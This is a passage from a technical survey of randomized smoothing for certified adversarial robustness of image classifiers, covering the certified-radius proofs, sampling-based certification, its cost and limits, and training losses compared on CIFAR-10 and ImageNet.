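A high share cannot in fact fall that fast. Let u be a direction of length 1 and let Z be a standard Gaussian vector. The slope of p in the direction u is

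(1/σ) · E[ h(x + σZ) · (u·Z) ]

where h(z) is 1 if f assigns z to the class and 0 otherwise. To make the slope as steep as possible for a given share p, h should be 1 where u·Z is largest. If it were 1 at some point and 0 at another with a larger u·Z, exchanging the two would raise the average without changing the share. The steepest case is therefore a half-space again, and its slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. This is 0.40/σ at a share of 0.5, 0.18/σ at 0.9 and 0.027/σ at 0.99.

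Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale by exactly enough to compensate. Its derivative at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is at most 1/σ everywhere. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ therefore lowers Φ⁻¹ of the winner's share by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of a rival's share by at most the same amount. The gap between them starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) and shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, so it can't close before ‖δ‖ reaches R.

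Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, independently proved the same Lipschitz property. They studied saliency maps, which score each pixel by how much it influences a network's prediction. These scores can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas the theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about votes. Levine and colleagues therefore replaced each score with the flip of a biased coin. A score of 0.7, for example, becomes a flip that comes up 1 with probability 0.7. This turns the score into a random vote without changing its average. The theorem allows f to be random, so its half-space argument then applies.

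The theorem also covers classifiers that average the network's class probabilities over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) state this version in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, with the two highest average probabilities in place of p_A and p_B.

Both proofs limit how far the winner's share can fall at every distance, so the cutoff doesn't have to be one half. If a system acts whenever the share is above a threshold τ, no perturbation smaller than σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)) can stop it from acting. Delattre and colleagues use a low threshold for filters that flag unsafe combinations of text and images. With τ = 0.1, an input that gets half of the votes has a radius of 1.28σ, compared with zero under majority voting. A lower threshold makes flags harder to remove, but presumably flags more harmless inputs.

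Some certified defences enforce a Lipschitz bound by building the network from layers that cannot amplify a change in the input by more than a known factor. The gap between the two highest scores then gives a certified radius directly. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that smoothing imposes the same kind of limit by averaging. Unlike smoothing, the specially built networks need only one run per picture, and their guarantee involves no sampling error.

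### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, the worst classifier from the proof has the same p_A and p_B at x as the real one, but its smoothed prediction changes. Knowing p_A and p_B is therefore not enough to rule out that the network behaves like that classifier.

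This is true of every perturbation outside the ℓ2 ball of radius R. The set of perturbations that can be certified from the votes is therefore exactly this ball, and a better proof could not enlarge it.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the bound depends on f only through its votes at x, so the radius can be far too small for a particular classifier. The formula is tight because some classifier with these votes fails just beyond R, but a given network with the same votes may not. Two simple classifiers illustrate both cases.

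### A linear classifier, where the radius is exact

A linear classifier with two classes returns the sign of w·x + b, so it divides the space into two half-spaces. The distance from x to the boundary is

D = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

and any shorter perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. Smoothing doesn't change any of this classifier's predictions. The noise is symmetric around x, so more than half of the noisy copies land on the same side of the boundary as x itself, whatever σ is.

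The share on that side is p_A = Φ(D/σ). Putting this into the formula gives R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D, so the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary changes the prediction as soon as the perturbation is longer than R.

The radius of a linear classifier doesn't depend on σ. If D is 0.64, for example, p_A falls from 0.9 at σ = 0.5 to 0.74 at σ = 1, but the radius is 0.64 both times. This explains the break-even point in the earlier example. Doubling the noise increases the radius only if the network keeps more of its votes than a linear classifier would. The network in the example kept 75%, just above the linear classifier's 74%, so its radius barely grew.

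### A true radius of infinity and a certified radius of 0.1

Cohen and colleagues also constructed a classifier for which the certificate is almost worthless. Its input is again a single number, and σ is 1. The base classifier returns "inner" between −t and t, and "outer" everywhere else. If t is about 0.613, noise around the input 0 lands outside the interval 54% of the time, so the smoothed classifier returns "outer" there. The certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.54), which is 0.1.

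Gaussian noise is most likely to land in an interval of fixed width when it is centred on that interval. Moving the input away from 0 in either direction can therefore only add votes for "outer". The smoothed classifier returns "outer" for every input, so its true radius at 0 is infinite.

| Distance from 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share of "outer" | 54% | 59% | 70% | 92% |
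| Lowest share consistent with 54% at 0 | 54% | 34% | 18% | 3% |

The bottom row describes a linear classifier whose boundary is 0.1 away from the input. At 0 it gets the same votes as the interval classifier, and the formula uses only the votes, so it gives both the same certified radius. Widening the interval so that t approaches 0.674 brings the certified radius arbitrarily close to zero, while the true radius remains infinite.

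(The base classifier returns "inner" at 0, and smoothing has removed that class altogether. If inputs near 0 really do belong to "inner", the smoothed classifier gets them wrong, with perfect robustness.)

Extra information could distinguish the two classifiers. At 0, the interval classifier's share of votes has a slope of zero, while the linear classifier's share changes at a rate of 0.40 per unit of distance. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses this slope to certify larger radii. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also certifies larger radii, by assuming that the base classifier is itself Lipschitz.

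## Estimating the certificate by sampling

The certified radius depends on p_A, the winning class A's share of the votes, which is an integral over the space of noise vectors z:

p_A = ∫ 1[f(x + z) = A] · φ_σ(z) dz

Here φ_σ is the density of the noise, and the bracket is 1 where f returns A and 0 elsewhere. For a linear classifier, the region where f returns A is a half-space, and Φ gives p_A exactly. For a deep network, that region has no usable description, so nobody can compute p_A exactly. Even approximating the integral on a grid with two points per dimension would take 2³⁰⁷² runs of the network for one CIFAR-10 image.

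Random sampling avoids this problem. If we run f on n independent noisy copies, the observed share of votes has a standard error of √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), regardless of how many pixels the image has. With 100,000 copies, that is at most 0.0016. But the certificate then holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

Cohen and colleagues wrote two sampling algorithms. PREDICT returns only a class, and CERTIFY returns a class and a radius.

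### PREDICT

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies and counts the votes for the two most common classes. It then computes the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. If that probability is at most α, usually 0.001, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. It returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer with probability at most α.

When only two classes are in contention, the leader needs at least 67% of the copies for an answer if there are 100 copies, but only about 51.7% if there are 10,000.

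### CERTIFY

CERTIFY has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class, k.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The bound in step 3 is one end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard tool from 1934. It is the value of p that solves

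P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) = α

If the true share were any lower than this, a count of k or more would have a probability below α.

Suppose 83% of the votes go to "frog" with σ = 0.25, as in the earlier example. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.83, the radius would be 0.239. With 83,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower bound is 0.826 and the radius is 0.235. With 830 out of 1,000, the radius falls to about 0.20, and with 83 out of 100, to about 0.12.

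The guess needs its own sample because the Clopper–Pearson interval is valid only if the class was fixed before the count. A class picked for its high count in a sample is probably overrepresented there. A wrong guess does little harm, since the guessed class then has at most half of the votes and CERTIFY almost always abstains.

CERTIFY uses the simpler radius formula. The full formula also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's share, so α has to be split between the two bounds. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, found that this split loosens the bounds very little. On a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1, the full formula raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. This gain is larger than Cohen and colleagues' remarks about a single dominant runner-up would suggest, perhaps because heavy noise spreads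 the votes over more classes.

### What the 0.1% covers

α limits the chance that an unlucky draw of noise leads CERTIFY to issue a false certificate for a given picture. It is not the chance that an attack succeeds. If the bound on p_A is correct, no perturbation shorter than the radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer, so an attacker who tries a million of them gains nothing. If the bound is too high, the certificate may still be true, because the radius assumes the worst possible classifier with those votes. The 0.1% also has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

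The failure probability applies to each picture separately, so a test set of 10,000 pictures could have around ten false certificates. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for this. For a measured certified accuracy of 61% on 10,000 pictures, it gives a true value of at least 60.8%, with 99.9% confidence. For 49% on the 500 ImageNet pictures they tested, it gives 48.0%. They considered the difference negligible and reported the uncorrected figures, as most later papers do. (The choice of 500 pictures matters more. It adds a standard error of about two percentage points, which the correction doesn't include.)

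### The ceiling on the radius

Suppose that all n votes agree. Then k = n, and the probability of n votes out of n is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a lower bound of α^{1/n}, so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^{1/n})

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound is at most 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, even for a classifier that gives every input the same label.

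| Noisy copies | Ceiling | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 0.52 | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Certified accuracy curves end in a sudden drop because every picture with a unanimous vote gets the same radius, the largest the sample size allows. Beyond that radius, none of these pictures count as certified. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.0, because the maximum radius was 1.91. The zero comes from the sample size and is not evidence that attacks of length 2.0 would succeed.

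Raising the ceiling on the certified radius takes many more samples. A radius of 4σ needs about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ needs 24 million. The choice of α matters much less. Reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

The ceiling is also slightly lower than it has to be. If the true p_A is above 0.99993, the Clopper–Pearson bound can never exceed it, so the failure probability is zero and the permitted 0.1% goes unused. Voráček uses this allowance by drawing a random number W uniformly between 0 and 1. After a unanimous vote, the lower bound becomes (α/W)^{1/n}. For W = 0.5, this raises the ceiling to 3.84σ, and one draw in a hundred raises it to about 4.1σ or more. The curve then ends in a steep slope instead of a vertical drop. The failure probability is still 0.1%, although, oddly, a unanimous vote gets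 an infinite radius when W is below α, which happens one time in a thousand.

### Computing cost and abstentions

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that speed, the CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than two months, which explains why they certified a sample of only 500 ImageNet images.

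Certification is still slow on newer hardware. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that an A100, a data-centre processor, took 9.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture with the same 110-layer architecture and 123.5 seconds for an ImageNet picture with a different network. A Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, needed more than 11 minutes for one CIFAR-10 picture, even with a small network.

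PREDICT takes much less computation because identifying the most common class requires fewer noisy copies than measuring its share precisely. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

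With 100 copies, most abstentions were on pictures that the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway, so the small sample lowered accuracy by only four points.

A system that only has to give robust answers can use PREDICT. If it also needs a certified radius for a particular answer, it must run CERTIFY on the picture it receives, even though an attacker may already have altered that picture. The certificate is still useful because the guarantee is symmetric. If the received picture has a certified radius of 0.5, the original gets the same answer as long as the attacker changed it by less than 0.5.

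### Forcing an abstention

A certificate guarantees that the ideal smoothed classifier, which takes infinitely many votes, keeps the same answer within the certified radius, but PREDICT may not return that answer. An attacker can look for a perturbation within the radius that leaves the top class barely ahead, and if the attacker finds one, PREDICT will usually abstain.

If all the other votes for the earlier frog picture go to "bird", a shift of 0.23, just inside the certified radius, reduces the share for "frog" to 51.4% in the worst case. PREDICT with 100 copies requires at least 67 votes for "frog", so it would then abstain more than 99% of the time.

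Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top class keeps a clear lead. For PREDICT with 100 copies to return an answer at least 99.9% of the time, "frog" needs a share of about 80%, which the half-space bound guarantees only for shifts up to about 0.03. With 10,000 copies, a share of about 53% is enough, and the radius is about 0.22. An attacker can therefore easily make PREDICT abstain when it uses only 100 copies, which matters if an abstention stops a machine or sends the case to a human reviewer.

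### Stopping early with the same guarantee

Many uses of a certificate only require knowing whether a picture's radius reaches some threshold, such as 0.5. With σ = 1, it does if p_A is above Φ(0.5), or about 69%. If the first few dozen votes all agree, there is little point in collecting the remaining 99,900.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't permit stopping early, because its 0.1% error probability applies to a single check of the votes. Checking after every vote and stopping at the first favourable result creates many chances to be wrong. Voráček uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that all hold at once with probability 1 − α, so the algorithm can stop after any vote.

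One of his two constructions checks the votes only at certain sample sizes, such as 2, 4, 8 and so on, and allocates a fraction 1/(k(k+1)) of α to the k-th check. These fractions add up to 1.

The other construction is an imaginary betting game. For each possible value p of the true share, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every vote, at odds that would be fair if p were correct. The gambler divides the money according to the votes so far, not according to p, so the same record of votes can be used for every game. If p is correct, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α units is at most α, so the algorithm rules out p if the wealth reaches that threshold, here 1,000 units. In the 69% example, about 25 unanimous votes are enough to decide.

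Voráček compared the betting method with an earlier adaptive method on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1:

| Radius to decide | Earlier adaptive method | Betting method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 samples | 531 samples |
| 1.25 | 3,593 samples | 2,169 samples |
| 2.0 | 4,623 samples | 2,130 samples |

These averages depend heavily on the network. After retraining, the same comparison at radius 0.5 gave 4,150 and 2,206 samples, presumably because more pictures had shares close to the threshold.

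The original guarantee still holds, with the same α for every image. But the algorithm stops as soon as the test at the chosen radius is settled, so it doesn't measure how much larger the certified radius could be.

### An approximation in place of the votes

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, from April 2026, nearly eliminates the noisy runs. It runs the network once on the clean image and uses a linear approximation to estimate how noise would change the network's internal features. From this it derives a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and uses the count to compute the Clopper–Pearson bound and, with the usual formula, the radius. Certification takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet.

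The original guarantee no longer holds, because the confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, while the theorem needs a bound on the network's own votes. The paper proves that the last step of the approximation, from Gaussian network outputs to a Dirichlet distribution, is accurate when those outputs vary little. But it gives no usable number for the error, and the algorithm does not correct for it. The linear approximation is also doubtful, since it is meant for small perturbations and a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 has a length of about 28 at σ = 0.5.

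The paper's own results show that the reported figures cannot be certified accuracies for the smoothed classifier. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, sampling found a certified majority for the correct class on 8.4% of pictures, while the approximation gave 85.4%. At a radius of 1.0, the approximation gave 75.2%. The network would have to classify at least 97.7% of the noisy copies correctly for each of those pictures, and sampling found no pictures where it did.

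### Guarantees that hold on average

In *RRISE* (June 2026), Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues also replace the noisy runs with a single run, but they measure the error this introduces. They train a second network to predict from a clean picture how the votes would divide. The training targets come from 10,000 noisy runs on each training picture.

They then take a separate calibration set, sample real votes for each picture, and record how much the second network overestimates the top class's share. They use these errors to choose a safety margin large enough for most of the calibration pictures. For a new picture, the method subtracts the margin from the predicted share and puts the result into the radius formula.

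On CIFAR-10, this method certified 70.3% of the test pictures correctly at a radius above zero, compared with 70.9% for ordinary sampling with 10,000 copies. Preparing the second network takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after about 50,000 pictures.

The guarantee is weaker than CERTIFY's usual one in two ways. First, the main experiments allow a failure probability of 25%, including for the sampling baseline, whereas CERTIFY normally allows 0.1%. Second, the 25% is an average over pictures drawn from the same source as the calibration set, so the failures could be concentrated in one difficult class. An attacker's pictures do not come from that source. The second network receives the picture without added noise, so it may itself be easy to attack, and the calibration does not protect against that.

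*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) deals with altered pictures directly. It uses a proxy, a test that takes little compute, to decide whether to approve a prediction. One simple proxy approves a prediction if the network's confidence on a single noisy copy of the picture exceeds a threshold. The method sets the threshold so that, on average, for at most 5% of future pictures, an attacker has changed the prediction and the proxy still approves it.

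This works because the proxy also runs on noisy inputs, so the Gaussian bound limits how much an attacker can raise its error rate. With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of 0.14, an average error rate of 2.7% can rise to at most 5%. Only the original pictures have to resemble the calibration set.

On ImageNet at that radius, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs certified 70.1% of pictures, whether or not the label was right. The proxy alone approved 56.1%, using one run for the approval and another 50 to choose the label by majority vote. A combined version, which falls back on the ordinary certificate when the proxy rejects a picture, approved 72.4% with an average of 829 runs. Both proxy versions limit the average rate of false approvals but no longer provide a guarantee for each individual picture.

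### Counting only some of the votes

Another way to get larger radii is to discard the noisy copies that the network classifies with low confidence. The radius formula must still use each class's share of all the copies, including the discarded ones. Khilji and colleagues measured how much dividing by only the kept copies matters in the released code of AuditVotes, which keeps only copies classified with a confidence above 0.9. They used a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5.

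| Method | Share of pictures reported as certified |
|---|---|
| Filtered votes, divided by the copies kept | 60.1% |
| Filtered votes, divided by all copies | 32.0% |
| No filter | 39.2% |

The filter kept about half of the copies. Only the last two rows are valid certified accuracies, so nearly half of the reported figure was unproven, and filtering did worse than counting every vote.

Khilji and colleagues checked 128 pictures, selected without looking at the network's outputs, for label changes inside the claimed radii. They found a change for 12 of the pictures and confirmed each one with fresh samples. More sampling would not fix these certificates, because the error is in the quantity that the samples estimate.

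(PREDICT also ignores some votes, since it compares only the top two classes. That is harmless, because it only has to find out which class is ahead at one input and makes no claim about a radius.)

Some filters allow a better bound. Khilji and colleagues built one that keeps two separate bands of noisy copies, and proved a limit on how widely those copies can vary. This let them apply the Rényi bound directly to the filtered votes. On 2,000 new pictures similar to those in CIFAR-10, the Rényi bound certified 892 correctly at a radius of 0.2, compared with 725 when they divided by the total number of copies. Smoothing without a filter certified 948.

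## Training the classifier on noisy inputs

The radius formula is valid for any base classifier f, but the radius is useful only if f gives the right class on most noisy copies of a picture, and ordinary networks seldom do. Lecuyer and colleagues found that PixelDP had almost no certified accuracy when they left the noise out of training. In the previous section, the CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise had a certified accuracy of only 8.4%, less than the 10% a classifier would get by always giving the same class.

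A noise vector for a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 components, and the square of each averages σ². Its length is therefore about σ√3072, or 13.9 at σ = 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Almost every noisy copy of the frog picture lies between 13.3 and 14.4 away from the original. Practically no copy lands close to the original, even though the noise density is highest there, because there is so much more volume further out.

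At this noise level, a colour value typically shifts by about 64 steps out of 255, independently of its neighbours, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar colours. Cohen and colleagues point out that the distributions of noisy and clean photographs hardly overlap once σ is moderately high. Ordinary training uses only clean photographs, so it does not train the network to classify the noisy copies used in the vote.

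The usual remedy is noise-augmented training, which Cohen and colleagues took over from PixelDP. (Another is to leave the network alone and remove the noise from each copy first.) The training loop differs from the ordinary one only in its second step:

1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each picture, and keep its label.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the batch.
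4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, and go on to the next batch.

Training on CIFAR-10 typically takes about 150 passes through the training set, so the network processes 150 different noisy versions of each picture and never the original. Leaving out the originals does no harm, because the smoothed classifier uses only the network's predictions on noisy pictures.

### What the loss has to do with the votes

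Ideally, training would maximise the probability of a correct vote. For a picture x with label y and a noise vector z, Cohen and colleagues take the goal to be a high value of

log P(f(x + z) = y)

summed over the training set. A vote is either right or wrong, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it as it was, and it provides no gradient to follow. They therefore replace the vote with F_y(x + z), the probability that the network gives to the correct label. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

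log E[F_y(x + z)] ≥ E[log F_y(x + z)]

The right-hand side is the negative of the cross-entropy loss on noisy images. Reducing that loss raises a lower bound on the left-hand side, which approximates the goal.

This is a reason to expect the method to work, but not a guarantee, because replacing votes with probabilities is an approximation and not a bound. The network with the lower loss can have the smaller certified radius. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on every noisy copy. All its votes are right, so its radius is unlimited, but its cross-entropy loss is 0.67. A second network gives the correct class 0.99 on nine copies out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth. Cross-entropy favours this network because its loss is 0.47, although its p_A is only 0.9 and its radius is 1.28σ. Cohen and colleagues suspected that a loss aimed more directly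 at certified accuracy could do better.

In experiments that varied the training noise but kept σ = 0.5 in the vote, certified accuracy was highest when the training noise was also 0.5. Too little training noise lowered it more than too much.

### When training noise makes things worse

*Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (Pal and Sulam, 2023) proved that training noise can also lower the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier. The paper considers two classes, 0 and 1, and a perfect learner, which finds the best possible classifier for any data it gets. The inputs of class 1 form one or more separate regions, surrounded by class 0. The interference distance is roughly the average distance between these regions, relative to the size of the whole space. The theorems use the smallest or the largest of those distances instead of the average.

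A perfect learner trained on noisy inputs gives each point the label most common among the inputs the noise could have moved there. Its classifier is already a smoothed version of the true labeling, and the vote over noisy copies of the input smooths it again.

If the regions are far apart, training on noisy inputs only hurts accuracy. Around a point just inside the curved edge of a round region, more than half of the noise lands outside, so the vote used in smoothing shrinks the region. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses this effect. Training noise shrinks the region further. Pal and Sulam prove that when the regions are round and the noise is uniform with a reach smaller than the gaps between them, training with any amount of noise causes more errors than training without it.

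If the regions are close together, training noise can merge them, which makes the smoothed classifier more likely to return their class. Pal and Sulam illustrate this with a one-dimensional example, given here with round numbers. Class 1 covers the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 5 to 9, everything else is class 0, and the test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 9. The voting noise is uniform, up to 8.2 in either direction, so it covers a length of 16.4. Class 1 has a total length of 8, less than half of that, so the smoothed classifier returns 0 for every input and is wrong 89% of the time.

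With training noise of up to 1.5 in either direction, the learner also labels the gap between 4 and 5 as class 1, because two thirds of the inputs within 1.5 of any point in the gap belong to that class. The region labeled 1 now has a length of 9, which is more than half of 16.4, so the vote returns 1 throughout. The smoothed classifier is wrong only in the gap, on 11% of inputs. If the gap were wider than 1.5, this amount of training noise would not fill it, and the error rate would stay high.

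Pal and Sulam derive an upper limit on the extra errors for arbitrary data. The limit grows with both the training noise and the voting noise, and some data with widely separated regions reach it. Proving that training noise helps therefore requires assumptions about the data.

On CIFAR-10, they trained networks with noise levels from 0 to 1 and measured clean accuracy on 4,000 test pictures. Some training noise always helped, and the best level was not generally the same as the level in the vote. They take this as a sign that real classes have a small interference distance. But they did not measure that distance on CIFAR-10, and they say that how to do so efficiently is an open problem. There is also a simpler explanation, which their theory leaves out by assuming a perfect learner. A real network that has processed only clean photographs has not learned what a noisy frog looks like. (Their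 formula for the perfect learner also ignores how common each original input is, so it is exact only for evenly spread inputs.)

Their result on the best noise level does not contradict that of Cohen and colleagues, who compared whole curves of certified accuracy. The level of training noise that makes the majority vote correct on the most inputs may not be the level that produces the largest majorities.

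### Four losses aimed at a larger radius

Several methods change the loss to enlarge the certified radius. The loss in noise-augmented training is ℓ(F(x + z), y), averaged over the noise z. Here ℓ is the cross-entropy between the network's class probabilities and a target, which can be a label or another list of probabilities.

Stability training, which Li and colleagues proposed together with their Rényi bound, applies the label only to the clean picture and adds a penalty if noise changes the network's output:

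ℓ(F(x), y) + λ · ℓ(F(x), F(x + z))

λ sets the weight of the penalty. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, tried five values of λ at each noise level and kept the one with the best results. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 76.6% for plain noise-augmented training, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 43.3%, compared with 42.2%. The 1.1-point gain in certified accuracy is small next to the 4.3-point loss in clean accuracy. Jeong and Shin attribute this to the network having to do well on both clean and noisy images, although the vote uses only noisy ones.

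Salman and colleagues adapted adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. For each training picture, they look for an altered picture x̂ within a distance r of the original that maximises

−log E[F_y(x′ + z)]

over all candidates x′, and then train the network on noisy copies of x̂ with the original label. In practice they draw between one and eight noise vectors per picture, use them to estimate the gradient, take up to ten steps of an attack such as projected gradient descent, and reuse the same noise vectors for the training step.

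The position of the logarithm matters because a few noisy copies with a very low F_y can make the average of −log F_y large while most of the votes remain correct. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that maximised this average, and it worked poorly. With the logarithm outside the average, the attack has to lower the average probability itself. The attack also has to target the smoothed classifier, since Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

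They raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0, choosing the best of many networks separately for each radius. They reported that clean accuracy sometimes fell a little. Training with attacks of a larger r raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers it at small ones, so the size of the fall depends on r. With σ = 0.25, Jeong and Shin measured 73.4% clean accuracy for one of the released networks, about three points below plain training.

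Extra data helped mainly at small radii. Combining ImageNet pre-training with additional unlabelled images raised certified accuracy from 73% to 81% at radius 0.25, but made no real difference at radius 1.0.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the certified radius itself into the loss. Since votes have no useful gradient, they average the network's class probabilities over 16 noisy copies and put those averages into the radius formula. Let F̄_c be the average for class c, and let

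ξ = Φ⁻¹(F̄_y) − Φ⁻¹(the highest F̄_c among the other classes)

so that the radius is σξ/2. The loss is

−log F̄_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0)

where the second term applies only to pictures that the smoothed classifier already gets right. The first term is the approximate goal from the Jensen argument, estimated directly instead of through its floor. The second falls as the radius grows, until ξ reaches γ. This cut-off is necessary because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit near 0 and 1, and the gradient would explode. Zhai and colleagues set γ to 8, which corresponds to a radius of 4σ, just above the 3.81σ that CERTIFY can return with 100,000 votes.

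With σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 81% and a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 0.5, both well above plain training. Part of the gain came from the choice of test pictures. Their code used 500 consecutive pictures by default, and when Jeong and Shin evaluated the released network on all 10,000, they got 79.5% and 55.8%. The clean accuracy was still about three points above plain training. Zhai and colleagues also found that a larger λ lowers clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy at large radii.

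Jeong and Shin's own method, consistency regularization, leaves the label on the noisy copies and adds a penalty for disagreement among them:

ℓ(F(x + z), y) + λ · ℓ(F(x + z), F̄(x))

F̄(x) is the average of the network's class probabilities over the noisy copies. Two copies per picture are enough. Unlike MACER, this loss doesn't use average confidence as a stand-in for the share of votes. The trained networks were less confident but steadier, somewhat like the network that always gives 0.51.

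With σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 75.9%, less than a point below plain training, while certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 42.2% to 57.6%. But the penalty is smallest when the network confidently gives the same answer for every noisy copy, even if that answer is wrong. When λ was too large on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier often had the maximum radius at every input but was no more accurate than guessing.

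Jeong and Shin evaluated all these methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives certified accuracies at σ = 0.5. The last column is the average certified radius, counting misclassified pictures as zero.

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise-augmented | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 0.525 |
| Stability | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% | 0.521 |
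| Adversarial, standard settings | 64.4% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 21.8% | 0.689 |
| Adversarial, best released network | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 0.717 |
| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 0.691 |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% | 0.725 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 0.737 |

At this noise level, plain training took 4.6 hours, consistency regularization 8.7, MACER 14.1 and adversarial training 23.1, all on the same type of graphics card.

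### Four noisy copies per picture

In this table, three methods (adversarial training, MACER and consistency regularization) can, with suitable settings, gain more than 11 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.0 while losing at most 1.5 points of clean accuracy. The comparison with plain training is not quite fair, because plain training used one noisy copy of each picture per pass, while MACER used 16, adversarial training 8 and consistency regularization 2.

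Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) used four noisy copies of each picture for plain training in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. Clean accuracy was 81.3% at σ = 0.25 and 68.7% at σ = 0.5, three to five points higher than Jeong and Shin's figures, probably because of the extra copies. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at a radius of 2σ.

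| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, four copies | 81.3%, 50.0% | 68.7%, 23.7% | 51.5%, 6.0% |
| Adversarial | 73.4%, 57.0% | 65.3%, 33.7% | 43.7%, 18.4% |
| MACER | 78.7%, 55.9% | 64.7%, 34.0% | 39.5%, 18.6% |
| Consistency | 75.8%, 57.5% | 64.1%, 35.9% | 45.7%, 16.6% |

All three methods have lower clean accuracy than this baseline at every noise level. MACER, which appeared to gain accuracy at σ = 0.25, is 2.6 points below the baseline there and 12 points below it at σ = 1.0.

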